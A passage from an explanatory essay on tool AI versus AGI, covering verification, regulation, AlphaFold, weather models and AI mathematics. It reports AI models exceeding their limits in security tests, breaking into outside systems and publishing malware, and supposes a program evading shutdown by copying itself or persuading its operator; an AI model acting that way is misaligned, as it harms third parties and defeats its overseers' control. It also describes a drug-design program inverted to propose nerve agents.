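The reason is harder to provide. Suppose engineers relied only on tests to show that an engine's risk of failure is below one in a million per hour. To be 95% confident, they would need n hours without a failure, where

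(1 − 0.000001)^n = 0.05

That gives n ≈ 3 million hours, or about 340 years for one engine. Manufacturers can run many engines at once, and they understand how metal wears out. But nobody can estimate the risk of losing control of a superintelligence by counting how often it happens. Ordinary tests also reveal little about weaknesses that an opponent looks for, such as KataGo's trouble with rings.

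### Proving that a system is safe

Aguirre and Tegmark therefore put much of their hope in formal verification. In 2023, Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed that an AI write a program along with a proof that the program meets its specification, and that a much simpler program check the proof, as with the table for Los Alamos chess. People could then use the program without trusting the AI that wrote it.

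David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Bengio and Tegmark, described a more general approach in 2024, which they called guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts:

- a mathematical model of the world in which the system will act;
- a specification of which outcomes are acceptable;
- a verifier that proves the system will meet the specification, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it won't.

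Researchers can already prove simple properties of short programs and of small networks such as those for ACAS Xu. AI has also become much better at finding proofs since 2024. The world model and the specification are now probably the harder parts.

Aguirre gives the example of proving that people can shut a program down. A verifier might prove that pressing a button always stops the program on one computer. It would be much harder to prove that the program hasn't copied itself to another computer, or that it won't persuade the operator not to press the button. The proof about persuasion would need a mathematical model of human behaviour.

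One reader of Tegmark's post accepted that proofs could make software much more secure, but argued that nobody can prove that a program is no threat to anything in the world, or that a gene will never harm people, because nobody can list everything the proof would have to rule out. Proving even a physical lock secure is difficult. Zac Hatfield-Dodds has bet Ben Goldhaber that formal proof won't produce three lock designs that nobody can open without permission. The bet will be settled in 2027.

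Tegmark answers that people already insist on numerical limits for aircraft and reactors, so it would be crazy to launch AGI without them. If nobody can find a proof, or some other good reason to believe the number, he would not build the system.

### Does the definition assume what it has to show?

Another reader asked Tegmark about arguments that tools can seek power, or do great harm even under human control. Tegmark replied that he had defined tool AI as controllable, so a system without a quantitative guarantee wouldn't qualify, and that companies would have to provide the guarantee. The reader objected that most people think of a tool as something that does nothing on its own, whereas Tegmark's definition could include independent agents. The reader added that the proposal seemed to amount to "build AI safely", without enough detail to act on.

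Tegmark's definition of a tool works as a rule for regulators, just as a law can allow only safe drugs without assuming that any particular drug is safe. But Tegmark also claims that tools can do almost everything people want from AI, and his examples include self-driving cars and today's military systems. If a tool is by definition controllable, he first has to show that people can control each of these. If a tool is any system built for a specific job, the examples fit, but they may be unsafe, as MCAS was despite having only one job.

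Aguirre's three properties mostly avoid this problem. A regulator can find out how many kinds of task a system performs before knowing whether people can control it.

A third reader pointed out that people could use a safe tool to build a dangerous system, since a single question might lead a helpful assistant to write catastrophic code. Tegmark agreed that reasonable standards would ban completely unrestricted assistants and allow more limited ones. Regulators would then have to judge both whether an assistant obeys people and what it might help them do.

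### What people would give up

Aguirre thinks the world "may lose surprisingly little" by doing without AGI. Whether he is right depends on how much specialised tools can achieve in fields such as biology and mathematics. He accepts that cures for diseases would take longer, which he calls "a real cost", but argues that people can still build AGI later if they learn to do it safely, whereas they may not be able to undo a disaster. That is a good reason for caution, but later cures will not help people who die of those diseases in the meantime.

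He also expects tools to cause serious problems of their own:

- **Misuse:** A capable tool could do the work of a team of chemists for someone who wants a chemical weapon. Users can usually remove the safeguards from a model they can download, so Aguirre would restrict what companies release. He would also put an expert virology system in a higher tier, even if it was narrow and passive.
- **Jobs:** Fewer people would lose their jobs than with AGI, but Aguirre still expects "huge labor displacement" over several years. He suggests a basic income or a share of assets for everyone.
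- **Power:** A few companies or governments could control the best tools. Releasing models openly would spread that power but make misuse easier, so he prefers publicly owned AI and public stakes in AI companies.
- **Manipulation:** Companies could generate addictive content for each individual user.

Asked whether society can manage such tools, Aguirre answers with "a clear...maybe".

### Whether regulators can hold the line

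Narrow and general systems are hard to tell apart even among game-playing programs. Aguirre treats AlphaGo as narrow but lists MuZero, a later DeepMind program, as strongly general. MuZero can learn many games without being told their rules, but each trained copy plays only the game it learned. Whether MuZero counts as general depends on whether a regulator judges the learning method or the trained copy.

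Combining tools makes the boundary less clear. Aguirre supports joining them into larger systems that are general and highly capable, provided people can monitor and strictly control those systems. A regulator would have to examine the connections between the tools as well as the tools themselves, as with Drexler's services. Aguirre also acknowledges that it may be hard to build a very capable general adviser that nobody can easily turn into an agent.

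Tests can't reliably show that a model lacks an ability either. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that a treaty might limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data and require a low score on tests of AI research ability. But it notes that nobody can yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do. A model may score low only because the testers haven't found the right way to bring out the ability.

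Aguirre proposes making developers prove their case and keeping the computing caps as a backstop. The caps are precise, but they will become less effective over time. In image recognition, the computing needed for a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same happened with the most capable models, after five years a developer could match a model that took 10^27 operations by using about 10^25, because 2.5^5 is about 98. The agency would have to keep lowering the cap, and the cap would affect more ordinary computers as chips improved. Aguirre therefore presents the caps as a way to gain time.

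### Whether rivals would defect

In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme to build AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. In the Future of Life Institute's newsletter *Tool AI > Uncontrollable AGI*, Tegmark called this "a suicide race" because he expects both the United States and China to lose if either builds an AGI that nobody can control. He argues that the two countries would each restrict AGI out of self-interest, then work together to make other countries do the same.

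Some invented scores show when this works. Suppose a government gives a score of 100 to having the only AGI under its control, 50 to neither side having one, 0 to its rival having the only one, and −1,000 to humanity losing control. Let p be the probability that whoever builds AGI loses control of it. If the rival is holding back, the expected score from building it is

100 × (1 − p) − 1,000 × p

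This is more than 50 only if p is below about 4.5%. A government that believes the danger is greater will prefer to hold back.

The calculation changes if the rival is already building AGI and the overall risk is p whatever the government does. Holding back then scores −1,000 × p. Joining the race with an even chance of winning scores 50 × (1 − p) more. So even a government that fears losing control may race if it can't be sure that its rival has stopped. Aguirre therefore wants a treaty with strong verification, but a government that thinks p is very small still won't want to join one.

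Others think the same danger means the West should move faster. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, argues that the United States must not slow its defences while its adversaries improve their means of attack. Tegmark's plan would allow military tools, so work on defence could continue. But it would rule out any system that couldn't be shown to be controllable, even if a rival was using one.

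### Control without narrowness

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that AI needs drastic restrictions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they agree that people should keep AI as a tool, but they would limit the power people give it instead of its generality. They expect AI's abilities to keep growing and suggest controls from other kinds of engineering:

- giving a system access only to what it needs for its task;
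- monitoring it, and stopping it automatically if it crosses a safety threshold;
- making its actions reversible;
- using simpler, more reliable systems to supervise more capable ones.

A person wouldn't have to approve every step, which avoids the delay that Gwern described. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect businesses to avoid poorly controlled AI because it makes too many mistakes, and they look to regulation where the market fails. They cite self-driving cars, where the more cautious Waymo became the leader in safety, while Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind.

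Aguirre and Tegmark compare competition between countries over AI with the history of nuclear power. Governments that raced to build nuclear weapons did not race to build power stations, because a country that neglects safety suffers most of the accidents itself. The comparison covers accidents with civilian AI, and their analysis excludes military AI.

Their optimism depends partly on AI not becoming much more capable than people who use AI themselves. As a test, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. In spring 2025 a team of professional forecasters led the best bots by 20 points per question in a comparison by Metaculus, a forecasting site. By summer 2026 the two groups were statistically tied, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, so the prediction has narrowly held so far.

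The other difficulty is that people can set up the controls incorrectly. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes the kind of failure that Aguirre and Tegmark want to avoid. In four security tests, a configuration error left general models connected to the real internet, and the models broke into outside organisations' systems. In the worst case, Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 systems installed. When researchers reran parts of that test, the model stopped only if they gave it unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet.

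Better isolation would probably have prevented those break-ins, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view. But a chess engine in the same position could not have used the connection. Narrowness therefore protects people when isolation fails, though they can also control some systems that are not narrow.

Narayanan says in slides published by the World Bank that many proposed defences against superintelligence would concentrate corporate and government power and make society less resilient. Aguirre's plan carries this risk because it would let a regulator switch off powerful chips remotely. Aguirre suggests requiring several independent authorities to approve each licence, and letting regulators see how much computing a company does but not its data or models. These safeguards would reduce the risk, but the authorities would still have great power if they acted together.

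### Policy in late 2026

No country has adopted Aguirre's caps. A 2023 executive order in the United States required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act regulates general models and bans some uses of AI, but, as Aguirre points out, it does not treat AGI or superintelligence as an unacceptable risk.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The statement also acknowledges that AI tools could greatly improve health and prosperity.

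In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap. Because the cap is so low, the draft allows exceptions for fields such as self-driving cars and medical technology. The low cap also makes the definition of narrow AI more important, since a developer could avoid the ban by getting a system classified as an exception.

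A more modest argument for narrow tools comes from policing. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that building a tool for one task produces much of the evidence needed to judge it. The developers of a face-matching system have to define what counts as a correct match and test the system on examples with known answers. They can then calculate its error rate and check whether it makes more mistakes with some ethnic groups than others.

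When a general model summarises witness statements, there is no single correct summary to check its output against. A summary could contain only true sentences and still mislead an officer by leaving out an important detail. The model can also produce a convincing explanation that doesn't reflect how it reached its answer. Relins and Birks therefore doubt that expert testing or a human reviewer is enough to make general models safe for police work.

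They recommend using the simplest technology that will do the job, and pausing the use of general AI in police operations until there is adequate evidence about its safety. They acknowledge that narrow tools have also caused harm in criminal justice, but argue that researchers could measure those tools' errors and biases, and sometimes correct them.

Their proposal is easier to adopt than Aguirre's because a police force can apply it without a treaty or control over the world's chips. It also requires the force to check what kind of system a product runs on. A program that runs on a general language model has the same problems as that model, even if it may seem narrow because it has a single button marked "summarise statement".

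## AlphaFold and other specialised scientific models: benefits and misuse

Advocates of tool AI cite AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, more often than any other example. It does one job that used to take scientists years, and millions of people have used its results. It is therefore a good test of Aguirre's claim that tools can supply almost everything people want from AI.

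### From a string of letters to a shape

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does in a cell. Reading the order of the amino acids is cheap, but finding the shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more (Hill and Stein, 2026, *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*). Since the 1970s, researchers have published about 130,000 unique structures, which cover less than 0.1% of the proteins with known sequences.

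AlphaFold's input is the sequence, written as a string of letters. AlphaFold 2, the version that won its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, works roughly as follows:

- The program searches databases for related proteins in other species and lines up their sequences.
- Its neural network picks out pairs of positions that tend to change together. These often touch in the folded protein, because a mutation in one may do damage unless the other changes too.
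- The network combines these clues with patterns it learned from experimental structures, and places the atoms in space over several rounds of refinement.
- The output is a set of coordinates, with a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each amino acid.

Nobody can list AlphaFold's predictions for every input, because chains of 300 amino acids alone have 20^300 possible sequences, or about 10^390. But the program can return only coordinates and confidence scores, so people can confine it as easily as a chess engine. They can also check any single prediction by determining the protein's structure experimentally.

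### Blind tests

AlphaFold became known through the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a contest that takes place every two years. The biologist John Moult and his colleague Krzysztof Fidelis founded it in 1994. As The Decoder's *CASP15* explains, entrants predict structures that other scientists have already found by experiment but not yet published. The answers therefore can't be in a program's training data.

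In 2020 AlphaFold 2 matched the accuracy of experiments on 70 of nearly 100 protein sequences. CASP describes that year as the first in which many computed structures rivalled experimental ones. Predictions of complexes of several proteins improved greatly in 2022, but the 2024 results suggested a plateau in some areas. Entrants finished their 2026 predictions at the end of August, and CASP scheduled its conference for December.

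The contest results are stronger evidence about the program than KataGo's training games were about KataGo, because the organisers, rather than the developers, choose the test proteins. But nobody in the contest looks for sequences that will fool the program, so the results measure accuracy on the proteins biologists happen to study.

### What researchers did with 241 million structures

In 2021 Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's code and, with the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI), opened a free database of predictions. EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Database release notes* currently list 241,070,489 structures, more than 1,800 times the number of unique structures found by experiment. Over three million people in more than 190 countries have used the database, according to EMBL, the institute's parent organisation. In 2026 it gained 1.7 million predicted protein complexes, according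 to Labcompare's *1.7 Million Protein Complexes Added to AlphaFold Database*.

Hill and Stein measured AlphaFold's effect on research. They split about 547,000 well-documented proteins into those that already had an experimental structure in 2021, about 8%, and those that did not. AlphaFold added little to what people knew about the first group and a great deal to what they knew about the second, so if it affected research, the number of papers about the second group should have grown faster. For example, suppose papers about the first group rose from 1,000 to 1,100 and papers about the second rose from 100 to 132. The relative increase would be 1.32 / 1.10 = 1.2, or 20%.

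The real figure averaged 16 to 25% after the release and was 35 to 40% by 2024. This is a shift in research towards proteins that biologists had neglected, and doesn't show that total research grew by as much.

AlphaFold hasn't replaced experiments either. Hill and Stein found that researchers published experimental structures at almost the same rate as before, but how they worked changed. In X-ray crystallography, the most common experimental method, the analysis is much easier if it starts from the structure of a similar protein. By the end of the study, more than half of the starting structures researchers reported for proteins with no similar known structure came from AlphaFold.

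Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, found larger effects among AlphaFold's users. Researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted experimental structures at a rate 45 to 49% higher than other structural biologists, but published only 2.5% more papers. The two studies can both be right if AlphaFold's users were already busier than their colleagues. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers with similar careers to reduce this problem, but matching can't capture everything that makes a laboratory productive. According to Innovation Growth Lab's project page, *AI in Science*, Google DeepMind supported the study and Innovation Growth Lab kept full control of the methods.

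### A structure is not a medicine

Most drugs work by attaching to a protein, so a predicted protein structure can help chemists design a drug. Before that, biologists must establish what the protein does and whether changing its behaviour would help patients. Afterwards, researchers must make the molecule, test it on cells and animals, and run several stages of clinical trials. The whole process can take 15 years and cost $2.6 billion, according to figures quoted in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026).

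Hill and Stein looked for an effect at one of the earliest steps, laboratory tests of whether small molecules act on a protein. They found no increase in these tests for the newly predicted proteins in the three years after the release, but the estimate is imprecise and may miss some activity because drug companies keep many of their tests private. They think the likely reason is that biologists still know too little about what these proteins do, which the growth in basic research may eventually fix. A shortage of possible targets doesn't explain the result, since by one estimate drugs could act on as many as 4,500 human proteins, and approved drugs target only about 15% of them.

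Evidence from patents and clinical papers is more encouraging but mixed. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that papers linked to AlphaFold 2 were twice as likely to be cited in clinical articles, but individual researchers who used it saw no such increase. For patents, they found results similar to those for other recent advances in the field.

Few drugs designed with any kind of AI have reached clinical trials. Bilodeau reports that those drugs have done better than usual in phase 1, which mainly tests safety, but the advantage may not last into later phases. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a candidate drug for the nerve disease ALS, but the drug got no further than an early trial.

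Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that grew out of AlphaFold, is still preparing for its first clinical trials. When Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion of new funding in November, it reported positive results only from preclinical work. In February the company said that its new prediction system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, on a hard test of how proteins and small molecules fit together. Five years after the database opened, specialised AI has clearly helped biologists, but its effect on patients is mostly still to come. A general AI would face the same wait for clinical trials, so the delay isn't an argument against narrow tools.

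### Forecasting hurricanes

The benefits of AI are easier to measure in weather forecasting because forecasters find out within days whether a prediction was right. Conventional forecasts use supercomputers to solve the equations that govern air, heat and moisture. Google DeepMind's model, WeatherNext, learns from past weather instead. According to *WeatherNext* (2026), its developers trained it on nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and the records of almost 5,000 storms. The model predicts the next state of the atmosphere from the current one, then uses that prediction to make the next one, up to 15 days ahead.

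One forecast takes less than a minute on one of Google's AI chips, so forecasters can run the model 1,000 times for each storm and get a slightly different forecast each time. If 200 of those forecasts predict hurricane-force winds in a town, the estimated risk there is 20%. A model that gave the same answer every time would be less useful for this purpose, because forecasters want to see the range of possibilities.

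In tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist, compared its live forecasts with the US National Hurricane Center's official ones in WPLG Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). Up to 6 September, its five-day predictions of storms' paths were as much as 30% better than the center's. It matched the center on storm strength, but both did worse than HCCA, a method that blends several models and corrects their known biases.

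*How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that in October the model forecast from the start that Hurricane Isaias would hit the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models first pointed to Louisiana. The storm came ashore near Destin, in the Panhandle.

The center's forecasters still make the final decision. Dan Brown, the center's operations chief, told the news agency AFP that single models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next (eNCA, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, 2026). When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September, WeatherNext had the lowest average error, but its predicted path kept jumping around. The official forecast moved steadily east, and James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, thought it settled on the right track sooner. Average error doesn't measure how steady a forecast is, and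 officials who have to order an evacuation need one that doesn't reverse itself every six hours.

Specialised models can also do one part of a job well and another badly. In 2025 an AI model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts predicted storms' paths about as well as WeatherNext, but its forecasts of their strength were less accurate than assuming typical values for the place and season. The developers have since written a correction that cut the error by a factor of three when they applied it to the 2025 storms.

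WeatherNext is narrow because it takes in only weather data and produces only weather forecasts, but it covers more of that field than many of its rivals. Forecasters used to need coarse global models to predict a storm's path and detailed local ones to predict its strength. Google DeepMind replaced both with a single model that also forecasts everyday weather. The model divides the world into squares 28 kilometres across, which experts had thought too coarse to predict a storm's strength, and nobody fully understands why it works so well. Training one model on the whole field worked better here than using separate specialised parts, which Drexler had expected to be easier to build.

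### Whether general models have caught up

General models can now discuss proteins at length, but they are very bad at drawing them. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Calpha*, asked four leading chat models to write out the coordinates of 180 proteins, each up to 300 amino acids long, without using any tools. They scored the answers with a standard measure called the TM-score:

TM = (1/L) × Σ 1 / (1 + (dᵢ/d₀)²)

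Here L is the number of amino acids, dᵢ is the distance between the predicted and true positions of amino acid i after the two structures are aligned as closely as possible, and d₀ is a reference distance that increases with the protein's length. An amino acid in the right place adds 1 to the sum, one off by d₀ adds a half, and one far away adds almost nothing. A perfect prediction scores 1.

The table gives the average scores, rounded to two decimal places, on three sets of 60 proteins. The random walk is a chain that turns in random directions. ESMFold is a specialised program that Meta released in 2022.

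| System | FoldBench | CASP16 | Recent structures (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESMFold | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Calpha | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Random walk | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The chat models did little better than chance, and a four-year-old specialised program beat them by a huge margin. The test put the chat models at a disadvantage because they had to write hundreds of coordinates as text. With tools, any of them could have run ESMFold and returned its answer.

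In Calpha, Liu and colleagues tried to join the two kinds of system by placing a general language model between two specialised ones, so that all the information about the protein passes through the language model. They hope such a model will eventually use written knowledge to improve its predictions, but so far it hasn't. On chains of 300 to 600 amino acids, the combined system scored lower than the specialised parts connected directly, although differences in training may explain some of the gap. Training on proteins also lowered the language model's score on a set of general exam questions from 77.4% to 70.3%.

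General models do much better when the answer is a label or a judgement. Mungall and Joachimiak (2026), in *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence*, altered enzymes at one of the positions that carry out the chemical reaction. Claude Fable 5.2 classed only 3 of the 58 altered versions as still active. When the researchers made the same kind of change elsewhere in the chain, the model correctly ignored it in all 58 cases. For one bacterial enzyme, Fable 5.2 and two other models disagreed with the standard database about which position carries out the reaction, and evidence from related proteins strongly supported the models' answer.

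Mungall and Joachimiak didn't test specialised tools on these tasks, but they describe a separate comparison in which thirteen general models ranked protein variants in 276 tasks. The best general model beat most specialised predictors that use only the sequence, but not the leading specialised predictor.

A general model can also beat a weak specialist. *Intern-S1-Pro*, a 2026 report on a very large science model, compares it with Biology-Instruction, a smaller language model built for biology and trained on the same underlying data. The report gives the larger model a score of 78.14 against 2.57 for predicting how brightly proteins glow, and 72.70 against 19.79 for identifying what enzymes do. But the comparison leaves out the best specialised predictors, and Biology-Instruction is a poor stand-in for them.

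Making models larger may help less in biology than in language. *AI for Biologists* (2026) points out that larger protein models don't consistently predict the effects of mutations better than smaller ones. Text has a fairly stable vocabulary and grammar, while biological data ranges from molecules to whole organisms, and much of it doesn't exist yet.

The 2026 weather forecasting comparisons test WeatherNext against physics models, other weather models and human forecasters, but not against chatbots. To make these forecasts, a chatbot would have to take in measurements of the whole atmosphere, which it isn't built to do.

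Specialised models therefore still lead at detailed physical prediction. General models increasingly choose which specialised models to run and interpret the results, and Isomorphic Labs already combines its prediction models with AI agents. If governments banned general systems, scientists would still have the specialised models but would have to choose between them and interpret the results themselves, as hurricane forecasters do now. Research would probably go more slowly.

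### A drug-design program in reverse

Urbina and colleagues (2022) showed how easily people could misuse a tool of this kind. Their company searches for new drugs with an AI program that proposes molecules, predicts their effects and steers its search towards those with the best scores. The program normally takes points off molecules that it predicts will be toxic. For a security conference, the researchers made it reward toxicity instead. In under six hours it proposed about 40,000 molecules that it scored as highly toxic, including some known nerve agents.

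The program's users had full control of it. It stayed within its one task, produced only descriptions of molecules, and would have stopped whenever they told it to. Proving that it met its specification would not have protected anyone, because the users had chosen the specification. Users' control of a program therefore doesn't make it safe for everyone else. Karnofsky's distinction between advice and action doesn't help either, because the advice is what a poisoner would want.

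The researchers made none of the molecules, and some of the predictions were probably wrong. Someone who wanted to use one would still need a way to make it, the ingredients, the equipment, and enough skill to avoid being poisoned in the process. Turning AlphaFold's predictions into medicines takes a similar amount of further work. But a medicine also has to pass years of trials for safety and effectiveness, and a poison doesn't, so the harmful use may require fewer further steps.

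The harm a narrow tool can do depends mostly on its subject. WeatherNext could do little harm if stolen, because it only forecasts the weather. AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein the user already has in mind, so it helps an attacker less directly than a program that invents new molecules.

### Who may use biological models

In 2026 access to these models still depends largely on their developers' decisions. Hill and Stein note that Google DeepMind and EMBL left viral proteins out of the AlphaFold Database for safety reasons. That makes misuse less convenient but doesn't prevent it, because anyone can download AlphaFold 2 and run it on a viral protein. The developers of ESM3, a model that can design proteins, removed data on viruses and certain toxins before training the version they released. A user with the right data and skills may be able to restore some of that knowledge. Isomorphic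 Labs shares its drug-design system only with its partners, which makes misuse by outsiders harder but also keeps most scientists from using it.

Laws on AI mostly concern general models. The European Union's AI Act places its main duties for models on general-purpose ones, so these duties usually don't apply to a program that only predicts or designs molecules. The act also exempts AI that developers build and use solely for scientific research. The US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required companies to report models trained mainly on biological sequences if they were trained with more than 10^23 operations. This was a thousandth of the threshold for other models, because a biological model can be dangerous at a much smaller size.

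For the same reason, Aguirre's caps on computing power would do little to reduce this risk. His hard cap of 10^27 operations is 10,000 times the old American threshold for biological models. His stricter tier for expert virology systems addresses the risk more directly.

Governments have more established controls over turning a design into a substance. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans nerve agents, and member countries must monitor many of the chemicals used to make them. Many companies that make DNA to order also check customers and compare their orders with known dangerous sequences. Controls based on lists work best against known threats, but a design program can propose molecules and proteins that are on no list.

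## Mathematics: specialised provers and general models compared

Specialised programs still predict protein shapes far better than general models do, but in mathematics general models have overtaken specialised ones. The most successful AI systems for mathematics in 2024 were narrow, while general models found the most famous proofs of 2026. Mathematics is therefore the hardest test of Aguirre's claim that the world would lose little by doing without general AI.

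### AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2

In July 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, attempted the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's top school students. Together they solved four and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, the proof-checking language. It keeps a list of goals, which are the statements it still has to prove, and works on them as follows:

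- A neural network suggests several possible next steps.
- Lean carries out each step or returns an error.
- A valid step replaces a goal with simpler ones, and the program has to prove all of these.
- A search similar to KataGo's spends most of its time on the steps that look most promising. It ends when no goals are left.

To train AlphaProof, Google DeepMind used Gemini, its general language model, to translate about a million problems in ordinary language into tens of millions of Lean statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement, and learned from the attempts that Lean accepted. A bad translation did little harm, because AlphaProof could still practise on it.

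AlphaGeometry 2 handles only geometry. A language model suggests extra points and lines to draw, and a program with fixed rules works out what follows from them.

People translated the contest problems into formal language for both systems. Some solutions took up to three days, whereas the students had two sessions of four and a half hours each. Neither system solved the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

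### From school problems to open ones

A year later, several AI models solved five of the six Olympiad problems, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). General models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, kept to the students' time limit and reached gold-medal scores. Aristotle, a specialised system from the company Harmonic, also solved five, with proofs in Lean. So specialised provers had not fallen behind general models on contest problems, whose answers people already know.

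They did fall behind on open problems. The table lists some of the main results of 2026.

| 2026 | Result | What found the proof | How it was checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Disproof of the unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart | A general OpenAI model | Four mathematicians |
| August | Ten open problems | An internal version of OpenAI's Astra | Lean |
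| September | Navier–Stokes problem | About 10,000 agents running an unreleased OpenAI model | Lean |
| 6 October | Full or partial solutions to hundreds of open problems | An OpenAI model | Lean, for some of them |
| 18 October | Local smoothing conjecture | An OpenAI model | Lean |
| November | Riemann hypothesis | A mathematician working with internal versions of Claude, Anthropic's general model | Lean |

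The unit distance result came from "a straightforward query to a chatbot", according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. Noqta's *OpenAI Reasoning Model Disproves 80-Year-Old Erdős Math Conjecture* (2026) describes the system as a general-purpose reasoning model. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company's estimate that finding all ten of the August solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at the prices of an existing model.

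The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that staff gave different versions of the question to separate groups of agents, so that some tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others tried to make it break down. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group.

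Nearly 100 agents first took about 50 hours to settle a related question about fluids without viscosity. Staff then moved more agents to Navier–Stokes, gave them that solution and used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to pass the most useful ideas between groups. About 88 hours after the first agents started, one group had a proof that a fluid starting at rest can break down under a smooth outside force. GPT-6 Astra, another general model, took 17 more hours to write and check a Lean version.

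The local smoothing conjecture dates from 1991. Waves can focus very sharply, but according to the conjecture they do so only briefly, so the focusing at a typical moment is much weaker. 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* that the key to the AI proof was a newly constructed differential equation. OpenAI had the proof on 18 October and a Lean version the next day. The result also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room one needs to turn a needle.

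To measure overall progress, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in six months, more than in the years 1992 to 2025 combined. Only about a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 were counterexamples, so the models were not just disproving false conjectures. Mentions in papers are a rough guide to importance, but any reasonable ranking would still show an increase.

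OpenAI's account of the Navier–Stokes work mentions no specialised prover, and reports of the other results also credit general models. Companies that specialise in AI for mathematics had their clearest successes in formalisation, which turns an existing proof into one that a computer can check. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) credits one of them, Math Inc., with formalising proofs about the densest packing of spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. General models have caught up in formalisation too. *FLT* (Xena, 2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, reports that an internal Anthropic model formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in September.

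The comparison is somewhat unfair to specialised provers. If 10,000 agents had all run for the full 88 hours, that would be about 100 years of work for a single agent, and nobody appears to have given a specialised prover resources on that scale. But scale doesn't explain the October release. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model tried about 4,000 problems and that OpenAI published results on 372. Each result took three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing on average, which the paper very roughly prices at $100 to $1,000.

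### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematicians use Lean with Mathlib, a shared library that, according to Hales, contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. They can cite a theorem from the library in any proof instead of proving it again.

Here is a short proof that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem even_sum (a b m n : Nat)
    (ha : a = 2 * m) (hb : b = 2 * n) :
    a + b = 2 * (m + n) := by
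  rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]
```

The first three lines are the statement that if a is twice some whole number m, and b is twice some whole number n, then a + b is twice m + n. The last line is the proof, in which Lean rewrites the goal three times, using the two assumptions and then a library rule for multiplying out brackets.

| Fact used | What remains to be proved |
|---|---|
| (start) | a + b = 2 × (m + n) |
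| a = 2 × m | 2 × m + b = 2 × (m + n) |
| b = 2 × n | 2 × m + 2 × n = 2 × (m + n) |
| x × (y + z) = x × y + x × z | 2 × m + 2 × n = 2 × m + 2 × n |
| Anything equals itself | Nothing |

Lean expands the last line into a complete record of the inferences and passes it to a small program called the kernel. The kernel checks each inference by applying the cited rule and comparing the result with the record. It accepts the proof only if every inference matches and the conclusion is the stated theorem. Without the second rewrite, one side would still contain b and the other 2 × n, so Lean would reject the proof even though the theorem is true.

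The kernel is deterministic. It doesn't need to enumerate the infinitely many pairs of numbers the theorem covers, because it checks the proof, which has only a handful of steps.

The kernel also applies the same test to every proof, whether it came from a mathematician, a language model or a program that types at random. Like Stockfish's list of legal moves, it lets only valid steps through, whatever the neural network suggests. This guarantees more in mathematics than in chess, because a proof made entirely of valid steps establishes its theorem, while a legal chess move can still be a bad one.

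### Seventeen million lines

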